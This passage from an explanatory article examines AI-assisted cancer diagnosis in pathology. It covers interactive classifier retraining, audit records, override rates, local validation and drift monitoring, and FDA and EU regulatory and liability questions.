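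3. A small classifier trains on those labels and gives every other nucleus a probability $p$ of being a plasma cell.
4. The software shows the pathologist the nuclei with the smallest $|p - 0.5|$, which are the ones the classifier is least sure about.
5. The pathologist labels them, the classifier retrains, and the last three steps repeat.

Labelling a nucleus with a probability of 0.99 would improve the classifier little, because the pathologist would almost certainly agree with the prediction. A nucleus at 0.52 is close to the boundary between the two classes, so its label helps to place that boundary. *SpatialFinder* describes a related workflow that starts from automatic labels for all the nuclei, which a pathologist then corrects in small batches.

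Huang and colleagues tested nuclei.io in two crossover studies, one on plasma cells and one on colorectal cancer in lymph nodes, and report considerable improvements in both. LabMedica's *Customizable AI Tool Helps Pathologists Identify Diseased Cells* (2024) reports that diagnosis time fell from 209 to 79 seconds and that pathologists were "72% more accurate". The accuracy figure is hard to interpret. If it means that the share of correct diagnoses rose by 72%, pathologists without the tool were right at most 58% of the time, since 58% × 1.72 is about 100%. It could also refer to errors avoided or to sensitivity.

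Eric Yang, a pathologist who helped develop nuclei.io, also took part in a reader study. In Stanford Medicine's *AI tool gives pathologists speed, accuracy and a new way to collaborate* (2025), he describes unassisted reading as so tedious that he wanted to leave the room. A reader who feels that way may not search as hard without the tool, which would make the tool look better by comparison.

Yang also says the tool removes the need to order CD138, an antibody stain for plasma cells. This saves a day, but the stain is the one check that doesn't depend on how the pathologist and the classifier interpret H&E. If a pathologist keeps labelling another kind of cell as a plasma cell, the classifier will find more of those cells, and without the stain the mistake may go unnoticed.

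### What corrections can teach a model

Researchers validate a particular version of a model. Two pathologists who start with the same classifier on Monday may be using different versions by Friday, and a study of Monday's version doesn't show how accurate the later versions are.

Corrections are also a biased sample of the model's errors, because pathologists mostly correct what the software has marked. If they reject false alarms but never add missed cancers, a model retrained on their corrections learns to mark less. Pathologists then reject fewer marks, so the software seems to improve, even though it may be missing more cancers.

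One pathologist's mistakes can also affect colleagues' work. Suppose a pathologist habitually rejects the AI's marks on a type of small cancer that resembles atrophy. A model trained on those rejections learns to leave such cancers unmarked, and colleagues who would have recognised them no longer get the warning.

Accepted findings can also introduce errors into training data. Pathologists in the PulmoFoundation trial ended up agreeing with most of the AI's wrong labels. If their diagnoses had been used to retrain the model, those errors would have been treated as correct answers.

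Developers can reduce these risks by having several people label the same cells and taking a majority vote. This helps less when the labellers share a habit, as colleagues who trained together may. *NuCLS* describes a dataset of more than 220,000 labelled nuclei from breast cancers and introduces a method for estimating the right label from several people's answers. Nuclei.io's users can share their classifiers and run several of them on the same image. Disagreements between the classifiers could reveal one person's unusual labelling.

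Developers can also collect corrections, retrain the model on them all at once and test the new version before anyone uses it. Vanderbilt University's *Evaluating cell AI foundation models in kidney pathology with human-in-the-loop enrichment* (2025) describes this kind of retraining for three models that outline cell nuclei. Researchers combined the models' own labels with a smaller set of difficult regions that pathologists had corrected, and all three models improved. The best F1 score, which combines the share of real nuclei found with the share of detections that are real, rose from 0.78 to 0.82 after retraining. Retraining in batches is slower than learning during use, but each version has its own number and test results.

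### What to record

If the man with the atrophic glands turned out to have cancer two years later, the hospital would need these details to find out what happened.

| Record | In the invented case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and threshold | Version 3.1, marks scores above 0.50 | Which software produced the finding |
| Image | File, scanner and time of scan | Whether a poor scan explains the output |
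| Output | Score of 0.71, outline, Grade Group 1, 2 mm | What the software found |
| Display | Outline on at 10:42, off at 10:43 | Whether the pathologist could see the finding |
| Diagnosis before and after the AI | Before: none. After: benign | Whether the AI changed the diagnosis |
| Reason and evidence | Benign mimic, basal cells on stain | Why the pathologist disagreed |

The "before" entry is empty because the pathologist could see the outline from the start. In a concurrent read, nobody can reconstruct what the pathologist would have thought without the outline.

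The record has to identify the image file as well as the glass slide. Ibex scanned 38 benign slides three times on one scanner, and Galen Second Read correctly left 33 unflagged in each of two runs and 35 in the other. At least two slides therefore got a different result when scanned again. The FDA summary describes the network behind the software as deterministic, meaning the same image always produces the same output, so the difference must have come from the scans. A hospital that kept only the glass might be unable to reproduce the result the pathologist saw.

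An empty output should also be recorded. Galen Second Read gives a cancer score only if the amount of tissue in a scan and the proportion that is blurred are both within set limits. "No cancer found", "too blurred to score" and "never analysed" should be separate entries.

Software can store almost all of this automatically, and it needs to, because data entry contributed to delays in the second reads at one Articulate Pro hospital. The pathologist only has to enter the reason for disagreement, which takes one click with a list of five or six options, such as "benign mimic", "blurred or damaged tissue" and "cancer, but wrong grade". Listed reasons are also easier to count than free text, though a hurried pathologist may always choose the first option.

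### What override rates can reveal

With such records, a laboratory can calculate its *override rate*, the share of AI findings that pathologists reject. Let $a$ be the share of findings that are right, $r_c$ the share of right findings that pathologists reject, and $r_w$ the share of wrong ones they reject. Then

$$\text{override rate} = a\,r_c + (1-a)\,r_w$$

The laboratory knows only the left-hand side of the equation, and very different values on the right can produce the same result. Each of these invented laboratories has 1,000 AI findings and an override rate of 5%.

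| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings from the AI | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong findings rejected | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Right findings rejected | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong findings accepted | 0 | 150 | 40 |

Laboratory A has a good model and attentive pathologists. Laboratory B has a poor model, and its pathologists accept most of its errors. Laboratory C has the same model as A, but most of its overrides are mistakes. To tell them apart, each laboratory could ask a pathologist who hasn't seen the AI output or the report to re-read 100 of the accepted findings. On average, the re-read would find no errors at A, 16 at B and 4 at C. These figures exclude cancers that the software didn't mark, because there was no finding to reject.

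A high override rate can be equally misleading. In a study of 347 cases that pathologists had called benign, Galen Second Read flagged at least one slide in 53% of the truly benign cases. Its specificity per slide was 91.6%, but false alarms add up over a case's many slides. The software also flagged 81% of the cases in which the pathologists had missed cancer or ASAP. If 30 of every 1,000 benign reports were wrong, it would flag about 24 of the wrong reports and 515 of the correct ones. A pathologist who made no mistakes would override the software in 95% of the flagged cases.

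The product's reader study shows what people did with the flags. Twelve pathologists read slides with and without the software.

| | Missed cancers or ASAP corrected | Benign slides wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 83 |
| Pathologist 6 | 6 of 17 | 0 of 93 |
| Pathologist 7 | 10 of 13 | 8 of 89 |
| Pathologist 12 | 8 of 9 | 11 of 86 |
| All twelve | 41 of 113 | 36 of 1,027 |

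Pathologist 4 never changed a diagnosis, and Pathologist 6 changed few, all correctly. Pathologists 7 and 12 made almost half of the group's corrections and just over half of its new errors. Overall, the pathologists changed 77 benign diagnoses, and 36 of those changes were wrong. Further stains would catch some of these errors in practice, as the FDA summary points out.

The summary doesn't give the number of flags, but the first study's rates per slide suggest that the software flagged about 92 of the missed positive slides and 86 of the benign ones. If so, the pathologists accepted 45% of the right flags and 42% of the wrong ones, hardly better than choosing at random. This estimate could be far off because the two studies used different slides, but it shows why a laboratory should count right and wrong overrides separately.

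Changes in the override rate over time are more informative, if the model stays the same. If overrides jump from 5% to 12% in the week a laboratory changes its stain, the stain is the most likely cause. A slow fall with the same model and similar cases suggests that the pathologists have changed, perhaps because they trust the software more or are tired of checking it. If the model also learns from its users, nobody can tell whether a fall means that the software has improved or that the pathologists have become less careful.

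### Testing a tool locally and knowing when to stop

Retamero argues that a model trained on enough varied slides can work "out of the box" in any laboratory. The scanner and hospital effects that Olsson and others found are good reasons to test it anyway.

The College of American Pathologists recommends that laboratories moving to digital diagnosis compare at least 60 cases on screen and on glass, with agreement above 95%, as Sevim and colleagues report. This comparison checks whether a pathologist can diagnose from a scan, but 60 cases are far too few to test whether an AI tool misses cancer. If 30 of the 60 cases are malignant, a tool that misses 5% of cancers has a 21% chance of missing none of them. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1%, a laboratory would need to test it on about 300 cancers and find no misses.

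The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. When Vazzano and colleagues tested their lymph node software, they left out slides with artefacts, dead tissue, poor staining or equivocal diagnoses. This makes the reference standard cleaner, but a laboratory needs to know how the software handles those slides. The laboratory should also use cases that its pathologists reported before the software arrived, so that the AI can't have influenced the reference diagnoses. It can then run the software on new cases for a few weeks without showing anyone the output.

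Once the tool is in use, the laboratory has to watch for *drift*, a gradual or sudden change in the slides or in the software's performance. A quick way to do this, without needing diagnoses, is to track the share of slides flagged each week. If the software normally flags 30% of 400 slides, chance alone would usually keep the weekly figure between about 23% and 37%. The real range is wider because slides from the same patient tend to get the same result, so past weeks are a better guide than this calculation.

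Unusual results in a given week may only reflect an unusual mix of patients. Rescanning the same 50 glass slides every month rules out that explanation and tests the scanner and software together. Cutting and staining new sections from the same wax blocks tests the stain as well. Neither method shows whether the software still works on the current mix of diseases, so the laboratory also has to look for earlier benign reports in patients who are later diagnosed with cancer.

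The laboratory should decide in advance what would make it switch the tool off. A result attached to the wrong patient or an unannounced change of version would justify stopping at once. A new miss on the monthly slides, or two weeks outside the usual range, could lead to a pause until someone finds the cause. Somebody on site needs the authority to stop the tool without waiting for the manufacturer. After a stop, the laboratory can use the records to list every case the tool cleared since its last good test and have pathologists review them again.

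### What US regulators ask for

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021 as the first device of its type. According to the FDA, 16 pathologists read 527 slides with and without Paige Prostate. The study didn't assess the effect on the patient's final diagnosis, which usually depends on several biopsies. Ibex's Galen Second Read followed in January 2025 by a shorter route, which required Ibex to show that the product was substantially equivalent to Paige Prostate. The table also gives Paige Prostate's sensitivity, from MobiHealthNews' *Paige receives FDA De Novo clearance for AI to detect prostate cancer*, and its specificity, from a summary by the consultancy Innolitics.

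| | Paige Prostate | Galen Second Read |
|---|---|---|
| When the pathologist uses it | After a first review of the slide | After calling the case benign |
| What it shows | One point on a suspicious slide | An alert, a score and a heatmap |
| Readers and slides | 16 and 527 | 12 and 772 |
| Sensitivity without and with AI | 89.5% and 96.8% | 90.5% and 93.9% |
| Change in specificity (percentage points) | +1.1 (−0.7 to 3.4) | −3.2 (−4.3 to −1.9) |

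The two products are legally equivalent, but Galen Second Read found fewer extra cancers in its study than Paige Prostate did in its own, and it significantly increased false alarms. The studies used different slides and readers, so this doesn't show that Paige Prostate is better.

The federal rule for such devices, eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires manufacturers to test intended users with and without the software. The label must describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality, and instruct users to evaluate the whole image as they normally would. The rule doesn't require the software to record overrides or manufacturers to report how often users accept wrong output, although a reader study could measure that rate.

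A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve some future changes in advance, in a *predetermined change control plan*. The two known pathology plans are narrow. According to the FDA, ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates the risk that a prostate cancer will spread, has one for adding scanners. Proscia's slide viewer received one in August 2026 for supporting more scanners and other equipment (Goodpaster, 2026, *Proscia Receives New FDA 510(k) Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx*). Neither is for a diagnostic model that learns from each user's corrections. Galen Second Read has no such plan, according to 510k Database's *K241232 Galen™ Second Read™*. In its letter to Ibex, the FDA also notes that manufacturers must review, approve and document design changes even when no new submission is needed. It is hard to see how a company could do that for a classifier that changes several times in an afternoon.

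### What European law asks for, and from when

In the EU, software that helps diagnose disease from tissue comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. Manufacturers have to show that the software measures something relevant to the disease, measures it reliably and performs well in the patients it is meant for. Approval can differ between the EU and the US. In early 2025, Ibex's platform included several products certified under the EU regulation, while all but one were for research only in the United States, according to company text published by Imaging Technology News (2025).

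The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include diagnostic software that needs outside certification. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Other articles require automatic logs, which hospitals must keep for at least six months. That is short for pathology, where a missed cancer may take years to be discovered.

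None of these duties applies to pathology software yet. They were due in August 2027, but they were postponed by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Lewis Silkin says has been in force since 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI covered by EU product laws. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products affected. The better-known date of 2 December 2027 applies to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education.

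Retraining a tool could also change a hospital's legal position. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. A hospital that lets its pathologists' corrections alter a certified model would need to check whether this applies.

### Who answers for an error

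The regulatory documents leave the diagnosis with the pathologist. The FDA summary of Galen Second Read states that the pathologist makes the final determination and shouldn't base it on the software alone. With ArteraAI Prostate, the pathologist confirms that the slide contains cancer and approves the report before it goes to the doctor who requested it.

The pathologist who signs a report isn't necessarily the only one liable for an error in it. The law differs between countries, but an injured patient can often sue the pathologist or hospital for negligence, or the manufacturer for a defective product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a product's ability to keep learning after sale is also relevant to whether it is defective.

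The records described earlier would help to divide responsibility for a missed cancer. If the software marked the cancer and the pathologist dismissed the mark without opening the slide, the pathologist would have something to explain. If a faulty connection kept the mark from reaching the viewer, the hospital or its supplier would, and if the manufacturer had changed the threshold without telling anyone, the manufacturer would. The same records may worry pathologists, since a log of a dismissed mark would look bad in court even if dismissing it was reasonable at the time. A pathologist who fears this may accept doubtful marks or order needless stains. Hospitals could reduce the fear by giving the software errors that pathologists accept the same scrutiny as the marks they dismiss.

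A more basic objection is that naming a responsible pathologist doesn't give that person the time or means to check. When the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, it listed evaluation by a qualified pathologist as one of the things that reduce the risk of wrong results. That protection works only if the evaluation takes place. In the earlier example, Galen Second Read would flag about 540 of every 1,000 cases diagnosed as benign. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 45 hours and find about 24 missed cancers or ASAPs. A laboratory might well consider that worthwhile, but a pathologist with no spare hours would have to review the cases faster or take the time from other patients. Some tools also give only a label, so the pathologist is answerable for a result without being shown the basis for it.

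A named pathologist should still sign the report, because they can order a stain, speak to the surgeon or refuse to issue a doubtful report more quickly than a committee or a supplier can. But the hospital controls staffing, so it should be responsible for making the check possible. The AI Act partly reflects this by requiring hospitals to give the people who oversee high-risk systems the necessary training, authority and support, though this duty is also postponed. A hospital can use its trial period to measure how long a proper review takes, then allow that much time in the rota. If the display log later shows that review times have fallen from five minutes to 20 seconds, the hospital should find out why before another cancer is missed.
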